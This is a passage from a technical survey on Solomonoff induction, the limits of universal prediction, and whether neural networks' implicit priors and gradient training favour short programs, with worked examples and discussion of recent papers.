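The failure is surprising because one-part codes compress random data almost as well as Solomonoff's mixture. On any typical sequence from a computable source, the shortest program is longer than the mixture's log loss by at most a constant number of bits, however long the sequence. But a forecast depends on the difference between two code lengths, one for each possible next symbol, and a one-bit change in that difference doubles or halves the odds. Hutter doesn't suggest that one-part codes fail on the sequences people meet in practice, and thinks modest extra assumptions about the source or the losses might be enough to prove they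 work.

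## Can a computable learner be universal?

The guarantees for mixtures and for MDL hold when the true source is on the learner's list, so ideally the list would contain every computable source. A predictor is universal if its forecasts converge to the correct symbols on every sequence that some program prints. No computable predictor is universal, and researchers disagree about whether an incomputable universal predictor can still serve as a standard for the learners people build.

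### Why some bias is unavoidable

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the counting argument from the first section with functions on the 19 numbers from 0 to 18. Arithmetic is modulo 19, so only remainders after division by 19 matter. Suppose a learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, including about 15 quintillion for each possible value of f(0).

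Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. The cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, but it gives f(0) = 9. There are 361 straight lines, and the cubic belongs to a class of the same size, the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Exactly one member of each class fits the data. The statistical guarantee from the first section depends only on the size of the class, so it gives no reason to prefer the line. It would favor the line only if the cubic were treated as a member of the larger class of all 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, where a fit by luck is more likely.

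Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty. A learner that has seen the full solutions to ten problems still has to guess the eleventh, and the same count applies to whole functions as to labels. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function and dies if it answers wrongly. The true function is f(x) = x, and the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right on the fourth day. Selection helps with new inputs only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

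Solomonoff's answer is to favour short programs. This bias excludes no computable pattern, which is why it seemed to offer a universal method.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor is universal, as part of a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence of bits as follows.

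1. Compute the probability that p gives to a 1 as the next bit.
2. If this is below 1/2, make the next bit a 1. Otherwise, make it a 0.
3. Go back to step 1 with the longer sequence.

A program can carry out these steps because p is computable, so the sequence is computable too. But p never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts never converge to the correct values. Its loss is at least 1 bit at every step, while a predictor that runs the program for the sequence has zero loss. If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, the argument still works with a small tolerance in step 2, which keeps the probability of the correct bit below, say, 0.51.

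Laplace's rule, for example, estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. For this rule, the construction gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, and the rule assigns these bits the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. A mixture that includes the hypothesis "the bits alternate" would soon predict this sequence well, but the mixture is also a computable predictor, so the construction gives a different sequence on which the mixture fails.

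The sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, since its program only has to run the predictor and reverse each forecast. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses this to show that a yes-or-no predictor that eventually predicts every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself have at least about n bits. If it were much shorter, the sequence that reverses its forecasts would also have a program of up to n bits, and the predictor would always get that sequence wrong.

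Predictors of about this size exist for every n. Legg's predictor stores one number, h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose first k symbols match the data and predicts that program's next symbol. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 symbols. But no program can compute h for every n, since a short program could then replace the stored number and make the predictor smaller than the lower bound allows. So there is no general method for finding these predictors.

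### Levin's mixture and limit computability

Putnam's construction requires p to produce an output at every step. If p might run forever without producing one, the construction might never finish either. Levin's version of Solomonoff's mixture seems to avoid this construction because its list includes programs that may stop producing output. A program can enumerate this larger list, although no program can enumerate exactly the sources that never stop producing output. The larger list also includes the mixture itself.

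A program can also approximate the mixture's probability M(x) for any string x. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2⁻ᴸ whenever a new program of L bits prints x. The estimates only increase, and they converge to M(x). A function that a program can approximate from below is called lower semicomputable.

However, a forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall as both numbers increase. Suppose the programs found so far give M(x1) = 0.02 and M(x) = 0.04, so the forecast for a 1 is 1/2. If the search then finds programs worth 0.04 that continue with a 0, the forecast falls to 1/4. If it later finds programs worth 0.10 that continue with a 1, the forecast rises to 2/3. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that the forecasts are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Some program's estimates therefore converge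 to the right value, but one can't know when they are close.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof of the negative part. Suppose a program could approximate the mixture's forecasts from below. We could then start with a run of 1s and search for a length at which the forecast for another 1 exceeds 1/2. The search must succeed, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the mixture learns to predict it. We put a 0 there instead, continue with 1s, and search again. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the mixture gives a probability below 1/2 to infinitely many correct 0s, which contradicts its universality. The proof needs approximation from below because such an estimate stays above 1/2 once it has passed it. An ordinary converging estimate might fall back, so passing 1/2 would not show that the forecast itself exceeds 1/2.

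Anyone who wants to use the forecasts has to stop the approximation. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies. If no program can make that decision, it is hard to see how a person could. Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, removing the programs that stop producing output leaves a mixture that isn't even limit computable.

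### How much the choice of machine matters

Critics also object that each universal machine gives a different prior, and that the constant separating two machines can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if every program on the chosen machine is longer than m bits, the bound allows an error on every one of the first m predictions.

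They also show that adding any computable source to a universal mixture, with any weight below 1, gives another universal mixture. Suppose the new mixture gives weight 0.999 to the rival rule, which reverses parity's labels on strings longer than 20, and 0.001 to an ordinary universal mixture in which parity has weight 2⁻¹³⁶. If parity is correct, the new mixture predicts the first 2,097,151 labels almost perfectly, but then gives the correct label of the first length-21 string a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴⁶. Its total loss is still at most 10 bits more than that of the ordinary mixture. The prior has little effect on total loss here, but it determines the prediction for the first long string, so the small difference in total loss doesn't help someone who needs that prediction to be correct.

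The same paper also studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal mixture to choose actions for reward. Under one universal prior, AIXI expects zero reward forever if it departs from a particular fixed policy. It therefore follows that policy as long as the expected reward doesn't fall close to zero, and never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. This can't happen to a pure predictor, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

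A natural solution would be to find a machine that everyone has reason to use. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the ranking process never reaches a stable distribution. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine each have a short program for simulating the other. This should limit the bias that the choice of machine can introduce, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

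### Convergence without computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's approach often reply that the choice of universal machine stops mattering in the long run. Any two universal mixtures give every string the same probability up to a constant factor, and a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that their forecasts converge with probability one. They usually answer the objection that the method is incomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders can't use both replies, because computable approximations need not converge to one another.

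By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another predictor may give that sequence a positive probability. For example, suppose predictor A treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and predictor B gives half its weight to "all bits are 0" and half to the fair coin. If both see an endless run of 0s, A keeps forecasting the next 0 with probability 1/2, while B's forecast tends to 1. A's probability that all the remaining bits will be 0 stays at 0 and B's tends to 1, so their disagreement about this approaches the maximum possible.

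Neth claims only that nothing guarantees the approximations will agree, not that they all diverge. Allowing only approximations that give probability zero to the same events would guarantee agreement. But then all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Neth also considers the reply that the approximations are only tools for estimating one's real, incomputable probabilities. But a physical person or machine can plausibly act only on computable probabilities, so it is unclear what would make the incomputable ones theirs.

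Sterkenburg also objects to the idea that practical methods approximate Solomonoff's predictor. For any computable prediction method, someone can design a universal machine that, within some finite limit on computation, runs only that method. The method then counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor on that machine. Predictors A and B qualify, as does any neural network. The claim that machine learning is approaching Solomonoff's predictor would therefore be true whatever methods the field used.

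Sterkenburg finds the ideal almost as empty when taken as advice. Universality was meant to justify it, but no computable approximation is universal. The advice then amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks, "did we need all this math for that?" Universality also doesn't depend on counting the bits in a program, since feeding the machine other random inputs instead of fair coin flips can produce the same class of mixtures.

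This objection is strongest against a claim about one finished method. Unlike predictor A, a procedure can be designed to take every program into account eventually, given ever more computing time. But this does not constrain what the procedure predicts within any particular computing budget, which is what a user would want to know.

### A learner with all the information at hand

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch result and Putnam's theorem, and defend Solomonoff's predictor by changing the standard of success. They ask whether the predictor does nearly as well as any method its designer could realistically have used, which doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. A program with next year's sports results in its code would do better, but it isn't a relevant comparison because nobody could have written it.

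To make this precise, they give the universal machine an extra tape, q, which holds everything the designer has access to, such as programming languages, software, data and a copy of the web. Programs can read the tape, so they can point to something on it instead of containing it. A program that outputs the whole text of *Hamlet* can then be as short as the words "Text of Hamlet". The predictor M_q is Solomonoff's mixture on this machine.

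The theorem compares M_q with any other predictor p. Let M_qp be the same mixture with p's code also on the tape. The information that p holds about the data x, beyond what is in q, is the number of bits that the extra code saves:

I(p : x) = loss of M_q on x − loss of M_qp on x.

The theorem states that, for every predictor p and every finite sequence x,

loss of M_q on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x) + c,

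where the constant c depends only on the reference machine. The proof has three steps.

1. A short program can read p's code from the tape and run it. A mixture with p on its tape therefore loses at most a constant more than p does.
2. Adding q to that tape costs at most another constant, since programs can ignore q. So M_qp also loses at most a constant more than p.
3. The loss of p is therefore at least the loss of M_qp minus a constant. Subtracting it from the loss of M_q gives the theorem.

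Suppose x is a list of 1,000 coin flips that nothing in q helps to predict. A rival whose code contains the list has about 1,000 bits of information about x and no loss, while M_q loses about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code instead contains a billion random bits unrelated to x has almost no information about x. The earlier bound grows with the length of the rival's program, so it would allow M_q to lose a billion bits more than this second rival. The new theorem is much tighter in such cases.

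A second theorem covers the predictor's designer. If a program of r bits uses q and random numbers to write a predictor, the predictor holds on average at most r bits of information about x, plus a constant. The proof also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. So a short design procedure is very unlikely to produce a predictor that beats M_q by much. To apply this to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that physical processes, including the engineers' thinking, are computable and that q contains the engineers' information.

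### How far the theorem answers the critics

The theorem is compatible with no free lunch because it only compares predictors. If the true function on the 19 numbers is the cubic, M_q may well predict f(0) = 0 and be wrong. A rival that predicted the cubic from the start would need the cubic's four coefficients, which take about 17 bits to state. The theorem limits the rival's advantage over M_q to about 17 bits plus the constant. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. They know of no way to pick out the cubic before seeing all three observations, except by putting equivalent information into the program.

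Putnam's construction also works against M_q, though the resulting sequence is incomputable even with q. M_q loses at least a bit per symbol on it, but the theorem still holds because a rival that did much better would need a great deal of information about the sequence. The theorem fails if the learner must predict a definite 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes. An adversary can then make M_q wrong every time, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time with almost no information about the data. This failure doesn't appear under log loss because both of these confident rivals can incur unbounded loss. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a different bound might cover other losses, but they don't have one yet. The gap matters in practice because many decisions require a definite answer.

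Ebtekar and colleagues answer part of the objection about the choice of machine well. If q contains several programming languages, choosing the most suitable one takes only a pointer to it. Two people with different tapes can also apply the theorem to each other's predictors, so neither loses much more than the other unless the other's tape holds extra information about the data. But the reference machine still sets the constant c, and they propose that people agree on a machine that keeps c small. The layout of the tape also matters, and deciding what to make easy to find is an inductive bias. They point out that a library of every possible book is no help unless the librarian has put some books on display, because finding the right book otherwise takes as much information as writing it.

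The constant can matter a lot when there is little new data. Suppose q records a million 0s and the learner must then predict the next bit. If those 0s had been part of the sequence M_q was predicting, the probability it gave to a 1 would tend to zero as the run grew. Ebtekar and colleagues show that when the 0s are on the tape instead, this probability stays above a fixed positive number however long the run is. The learner has to compete with other predictors on the new data alone, and one of them, "the next bit is 1", is a very short program.

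Neth's argument is somewhat weaker against this theorem, which holds for every finite sequence and so doesn't rely on long-run convergence. But M_q is incomputable, and the guarantee doesn't apply to its approximations. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that any computable predictor can fall infinitely far behind another that takes about the same time to run and confidently predicts the opposite.

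They do describe an approximation with a weaker guarantee. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program a share 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. It competes with every rival that is both short and fast, but takes about 2ⁿ times as long as an n-bit rival. That factor is about a million for a 20-bit rival and about 10⁴¹ for parity at 136 bits, so the guarantee has no practical use even for a rule that fits on one line.

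### What would settle the dispute

The mathematics isn't in dispute. Sterkenburg and Neth don't challenge the regret theorem's proof, which appeared after their papers, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite Putnam's argument themselves. A computable learner can't be universal, even on a larger computer.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as guidance. Ebtekar and colleagues want to use M_q as a baseline. Suppose an image classifier tells water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. If M_q would make the same mistake on the same data, a better algorithm won't help and the designer should supply more information. If it wouldn't, there is room for a better algorithm. The distinction is useful, but nobody can run M_q to find out which case applies. Sterkenburg would rather study each real learner's biases directly and ask what kinds of data suit them. For now, the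 critics have the better case, because a standard that can't rank two computable learners on a given budget leaves out most of the choices designers face.

A regret theorem for learners with limited time could change this, if the slowdown were far smaller than 2ⁿ and the theorem covered definite predictions as well as log loss. Experiments could also help, if researchers fixed the machine, the tape and the computing budget before looking at the results. If program lengths on that one machine then predicted which rules many different networks learn, the ideal would have content that it lacks according to Sterkenburg's argument. If each kind of network needed its own machine, saying that networks approximate the ideal would add nothing to a description of each network's bias. Good performance alone can't settle the question, since every computable method, good or bad, approximates Solomonoff's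 predictor on some machine.

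## Do neural networks prefer short programs?

Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. That predictor is guaranteed to have an extra loss of at most log₂(1/w) bits for a rule of prior weight w. To have the same guarantee, a network would have to give some weight to every computable rule and a lot of weight to rules with short programs.

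A network's random starting weights give it an implicit prior over functions. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the chance that the network computes f with randomly drawn weights. Researchers estimate it by drawing weights many times and counting how often each function appears.

We can work out P(f) by hand for a very small network. One example is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that accepts when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. Both weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero.

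| Inputs accepted | Weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 01, 10 and 11 | both positive | 1/4 |
| none | both negative | 1/4 |
| 10 and 11 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, sum positive | 1/8 |
| 10 only | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, sum negative | 1/8 |
| 01 and 11 | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, sum positive | 1/8 |
| 01 only | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, sum negative | 1/8 |

The unit can't accept only 01 and 10, the inputs with an odd number of 1s. Accepting both requires two positive weights, and their sum is also positive, so the unit accepts 11 too. The rule therefore has prior probability zero, and a mixture over the unit's weights could never learn it. A network with a hidden layer can compute the rule and gives it positive prior probability, but applying the theorem also requires knowing how large that probability is.

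### Counting functions in a small network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the prior of a network with ten layers of 40 units each by drawing its weights at random 100 million times. Its inputs were the 128 binary strings of length 7, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express all of them. The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 labels and measured its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the string from left to right.

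Any given simple function came up far more often than any given complex one. But about 2^K functions have complexity K, so complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones. With the standard spread of starting weights, the probability of an individual function fell fast enough with complexity to cancel this growth, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity.

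The researchers then widened the spread of the weights from 1 to 8. In a network whose units use the smooth S-shaped function tanh, this leads to what physicists call a chaotic regime. The prior still favoured simple functions. The simplest were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, so each had a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁵. But the bias no longer cancelled the growth in the number of functions as complexity increased, so random weights nearly always gave a complex function. A slightly weaker bias is enough to cause this. If P(f) were proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex would together be about 1,000 times as likely.

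The same difference appeared after training. Mingard and colleagues trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the standard spread made far fewer mistakes than the chaotic one. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels did no better than chance.

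Changing the spread also changes where gradient training starts, so the chaotic network might have done worse for reasons unrelated to its prior. The researchers partly addressed this by predicting the results from the prior alone. For each level of complexity, they took the functions with the fewest errors, calculated their chance of fitting the training examples, and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The prediction matched the main trends in what both networks learned for several targets and training-set sizes.

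Larger networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, or on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, also did worse as the spread increased. The researchers could not calculate the same prediction for these networks, and they used a different measure of complexity, based on how many images lie close to a change of label. The effect also depends on the type of unit. The spread hardly changed the prior with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and are much more common today.

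A bias towards simple functions helps only if real problems are simple. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson argued in a 2024 paper on no-free-lunch theorems that real problems are simple and that neural networks have this bias. They found that networks designed for images could compress the labels of datasets from unrelated fields, and that even language models with random weights tended to generate low-complexity sequences. This helps explain why one kind of network works on many problems. But compressing a dataset shows only that the data have some structure the network can use. A network could do this while giving almost no weight to many other short programs.

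### Rare complex functions and common simple ones

Mingard and colleagues summarise the bias as an upper limit on the probability of a function f. P(f) is at most about 2^(−aK+b), where K is the complexity of f and a and b are constants. This limit makes complex functions rare, but Solomonoff's guarantee needs a lower limit, which would make every function with a short program common.

The upper limit alone is weak evidence that networks resemble Solomonoff's predictor, because any computable way of drawing functions at random satisfies such a limit. If a procedure produces f with probability 2⁻²⁰, a code matched to the procedure's probabilities describes f in about 20 bits, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most about 20 bits plus the length of the procedure's description. The single unit above also satisfies such a limit, but it never produces the odd-number rule.

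The even spread over complexities is better evidence, since it implies that the average function of complexity K has a weight of very roughly 2^(−K). But individual functions could still have almost no weight. Counting cannot identify them, because 100 million draws will usually miss any function with a probability much below 2⁻²⁷.

The functions in this experiment are also too small to test program length. The Python expression for parity takes 136 bits, more than the 128 bits needed to list all its labels. At this size, the Lempel–Ziv measure detects repetition in a table of labels, regardless of whether the rule has a short program that works for longer strings.

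### Why spare weights can favour simple rules

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, give a reason to expect some of this bias. They consider a wide network learning from labels produced by a narrower teacher network. The learner draws random weights for the wide network until it fits every training example, a method called guess and check. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) outline the argument in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

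Suppose a single guess computes the teacher's function with probability p. Finding that function takes 1/p guesses on average, and the guesses do not depend on the data, so the learner in effect chooses from about 1/p hypotheses. The guarantee for a finite class from the first section then holds with 1/p in place of the number of hypotheses, so (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough.

Spare weights can take any value without changing the rule a network computes, so p can be much larger than the chance of guessing one exact setting of all the weights. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and five hidden units are enough to compute the correct rule. A random guess computes it if those five units have the right 101 weights each and the other 995 units have an outgoing weight of 0. The incoming weights of those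 995 units can take any value, so only 1,500 of the 101,000 weights need particular values, and p is at least 3⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. With ε and δ at 1%, about 165,000 examples are enough. If every weight needed a particular value, the same formula would give about 11 million.

The argument assumes that a narrow network labels every example correctly, that the examples come from one distribution, and that the learner guesses its weights. The lower limit on p also falls as width increases. In the example, each extra hidden unit multiplies it by 1/3, because one more outgoing weight has to be 0. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in matrix factorisation, a simple model of a network, guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. They describe the result on width as the first proven case in which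 guessing does worse than gradient descent.

The calculation favors networks in which few weights matter. A rule with a short program can still need many such weights if the program repeats one step many times and the network has to store each repetition separately.

### From the volume of good weights to program length

The argument extends to weights that can take any real value, if we measure the volume of settings instead of counting them. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) considers a mixture of all the weight settings in a large cube, with a uniform prior. SLT stands for singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many settings compute the same function, and AIT stands for algorithmic information theory, the field of Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. The derivation has three steps.

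1. Choose any setting w*. Let V be the fraction of the cube where the network gives every label nearly the same probability as w* does, within a factor of 2^ε, on every input.
2. On N labelled examples, each setting in this region gives the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them.
3. The region has prior weight V, so the mixture's loss is at most the loss of w* plus log₂(1/V) + Nε bits.

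If V is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 0.001, the mixture loses at most 1,010 bits more than w* on 10,000 examples. The bound on total loss holds even if the inputs don't come from a fixed distribution. For example, a classifier could learn from pictures of animals outdoors and then receive pictures taken indoors. To allow this, the region must include only settings that agree with w* on every input the learner might receive, which may make V very small.

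This is the usual mixture bound, so it holds for any model with adjustable parameters, including polynomials. Linking it to program length would need a further result, which Bushnaq leaves as two conjectures about universal mixtures with limited time and memory. The first is that such a mixture predicts about as well as any setting of a network's weights, with an added loss of log₂(1/V) bits plus the length of the architecture's description. The second is that Bayesian learning on a network predicts about as well as any program within those limits, with an added loss of roughly the program's length.

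The second conjecture is the one that would give networks a guarantee like Solomonoff's. Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since some cannot simulate a universal machine. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but unused weights complicated the attempted proof because they can disturb the computation unless they have suitable values. Keeping them harmless multiplied the part of the bound that depends on program length by some factor above 1. The bound would still be useful with a factor of 2, for example, if the proof could be completed.

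Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved a result much like the first conjecture, for Solomonoff's full mixture. They construct one program that samples a model's weights, adding precision as more data arrive, and generates the data from them. The program produces any given dataset with the same probability as the Bayesian model, up to a constant factor. Solomonoff's mixture includes this program, so the mixture's loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant. For n independent observations, the leading terms of the bound are the loss of the best weights plus λ log n. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the required accuracy increases. It is half the number of parameters in ordinary models, which matches the ½ log n per parameter in the MDL section, but it can be smaller in networks.

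A rule with a large volume of good weights has a short code under Solomonoff's mixture. No one has proved the converse, that a rule with a short program has a large volume of good weights.

### Small circuits and small weights

Other results concern a network whose weights are as small as possible under some measure of size. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) relates a measure R of a ResNet's weights to the size of a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. In a ResNet, each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. R is the sum of the sizes of the weights, each scaled by how much it can affect the network's output.

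One half of the proof turns networks into circuits. If R is small, one can randomly delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections and rescale the rest, changing the output by only about ε. A small circuit can then simulate the remaining network. The other half combines a series of increasingly accurate circuits for a function into one ResNet with a small R. Jacot proves this for functions whose circuits grow quickly as the required accuracy increases, and the bounds also depend on how smooth the function is.

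Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square its size, so if the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R might lead to one with a million, even before counting constants. Ordinary training also doesn't minimise R, and Jacot leaves proving that gradient descent converges to a near-optimal circuit to future work.

The smallest circuit for a function can be much larger than the shortest program for it. A program for parity has the same length for inputs of any size, while a circuit needs more gates as the input grows. Jacot notes that circuit size and program length differ most when the program's running time is much longer than its description.

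Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly can avoid this problem. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies transformers that can loop any number of times and store each weight at a fixed precision. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function f, and let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights of any such network that computes f, divided by the square of the smallest nonzero weight allowed. As K(f) grows, the ratio of N(f) to K(f)/log₂ K(f) tends to 1. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight in a large matrix also carries information.

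This result comes closest to a real link with program length. It concerns a quantity that engineers penalise through weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks the weights a little at every step. But the theorem describes the best possible network and doesn't show that training finds it. For that network to compress nearly as well as the best two-part code, the penalty must also increase with the logarithm of that code's length, which nobody knows in advance. And because the theorem describes a limit for very complex functions, we can conclude little from it about a rule as short as parity.

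Musat also asked whether random weights in these networks give a prior like Solomonoff's, and found a partial negative answer. Suppose the weights are independent draws from the same distribution and the network grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with small weights tends to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. Whether the first case still gives a useful prior over programs is an open question.

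### Random sampling and gradient training

All the arguments about priors describe a learner that samples weights at random or averages over them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether stochastic gradient descent behaves similarly. They trained a network a million times, from different starting weights, to separate odd from even MNIST digits using 10,000 images. For each run, they recorded how the network labelled 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. Direct random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a model that matches random networks in the limit of infinite width.

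The average error was 1.88% for gradient training and 1.61% for the estimate of random sampling. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the probability under gradient training and 99.96% under random sampling. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers concluded that the main bias is in place before training begins, and found similar agreement for other architectures, datasets and training methods.

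The agreement is less surprising than 2¹⁰⁰ suggests, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. Two methods will then agree on whole functions if they agree on how hard each of the 100 images is. Agreement on difficulty is still informative, but it doesn't show that both methods would give the same labels on unusual inputs.

Experiments with real random sampling have given mixed results. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the space than those that don't, so almost any method would find them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports that experiments on small variants of MNIST supported the hypothesis. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein then used guess and check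 with up to 32 training examples and found that it generalised worse than gradient training. They attributed the earlier success to details of initialisation and loss scaling. Yang and colleagues, using much more data and a method from molecular physics, found that typical weights often did as well as trained ones or better.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. To do this they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from accuracies it has visited often, so it can measure combinations too rare for ordinary sampling to find. The table gives the accuracy on new MNIST images for their basic network of about 76,000 weights.

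| Training images | Typical random weights that fit them | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random weights fell from 30 points to 13.5, and it shrank in most of the other cases too. The researchers conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data increase. But part of the gap narrowed because both methods were getting closer to 100% accuracy. On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent grew when measured by the ratio of errors. Random weights made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors with 30 images, depending on the architecture, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, that ratio fell. The results support a strong bias in the architecture, but they don't show that gradient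 training adds little to it.

### What measurement would decide the matter

A useful test would separate program length from the measures that usually correlate with it. A rule that applies a simple scrambling step a million times has a short program, but its circuit may be huge, and a Lempel–Ziv method may compress its table of labels no better than a random one. If random networks are no more likely to produce such a rule than a particular truly random table, their bias is towards something other than short programs.

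Parity allows a cleaner version, in a looped network that accepts strings of any length. Let Pₙ be the probability that random weights give the parity label for every string up to length n. Pₙ cannot rise as n grows. If it levels off at a positive value, parity has a fixed prior weight, and a mixture over the weights has a finite bound on its total error, as under Solomonoff's prior. If Pₙ keeps falling by a constant factor for each extra bit, the prior in effect treats parity as needing a larger circuit at each length. Measuring the same probability for the rival rule would show how strongly the network favours parity on the first string longer than 20 bits. That preference could then be compared with the 112-bit difference between the two rules in Python.

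To test whether neural networks prefer short programs, researchers would need to choose a programming language and a list of rules before the experiment, include rules with similar circuits but different program lengths, and repeat the measurement on several architectures. A guarantee like Solomonoff's would need log₂(1/P(f)) to stay below a fixed multiple of program length, plus a constant, for every rule on the list. A single short rule with P(f) close to zero would break the guarantee, even if the fit were good on average.

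Simple counting can't reach such small probabilities. The Wang–Landau method can, but some of Pakman and colleagues' runs took more than three weeks on networks that are tiny by current standards. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from a trained network and estimate the volume of the surrounding weights that behave nearly the same way. For parity, one could start from weights known to compute the rule. The theorem needs a lower bound on the rule's prior weight, and the volume around those weights would give one.

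Even a favourable result would apply only to a learner that averages over weights. Researchers would still have to train networks by gradient descent and check whether they settle on each rule in the same list about as often as its prior probability predicts.

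## Does gradient training find the hypothesis the theorems speak of?

The MDL theorems assume that the learner finds the shortest two-part message, but gradient training stops when the available computing time runs out, whether or not it has found that message. Theorists have recently worked out how close to the shortest message a learner has to get. Experiments on parity suggest that ordinary training doesn't get anywhere near that close.

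### Nearly the shortest message

In their paper on imperfect compression, Li and colleagues consider a learner that may pick any hypothesis whose score is close to the lowest. The score is

λ × (bits to describe the hypothesis) + (bits to describe the data given the hypothesis),

where the number λ is the complexity penalty. Ordinary MDL uses λ = 1.

Suppose the learner's choice is always within C bits of the lowest score, the penalty is at least 1, and the true source is on the list with prior weight w. The cumulative squared error is then at most

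336 × λ × 2^(C/λ) / w.

At λ = 1, each bit of shortfall doubles the bound. A larger λ, meaning a heavier penalty, weakens this effect. For a shortfall of C = 100 bits, the factor λ × 2^(C/λ) is about 10³⁰ at λ = 1 but about 190 at λ = 70. Li and colleagues also construct cases in which the error comes within a constant factor of the bound.

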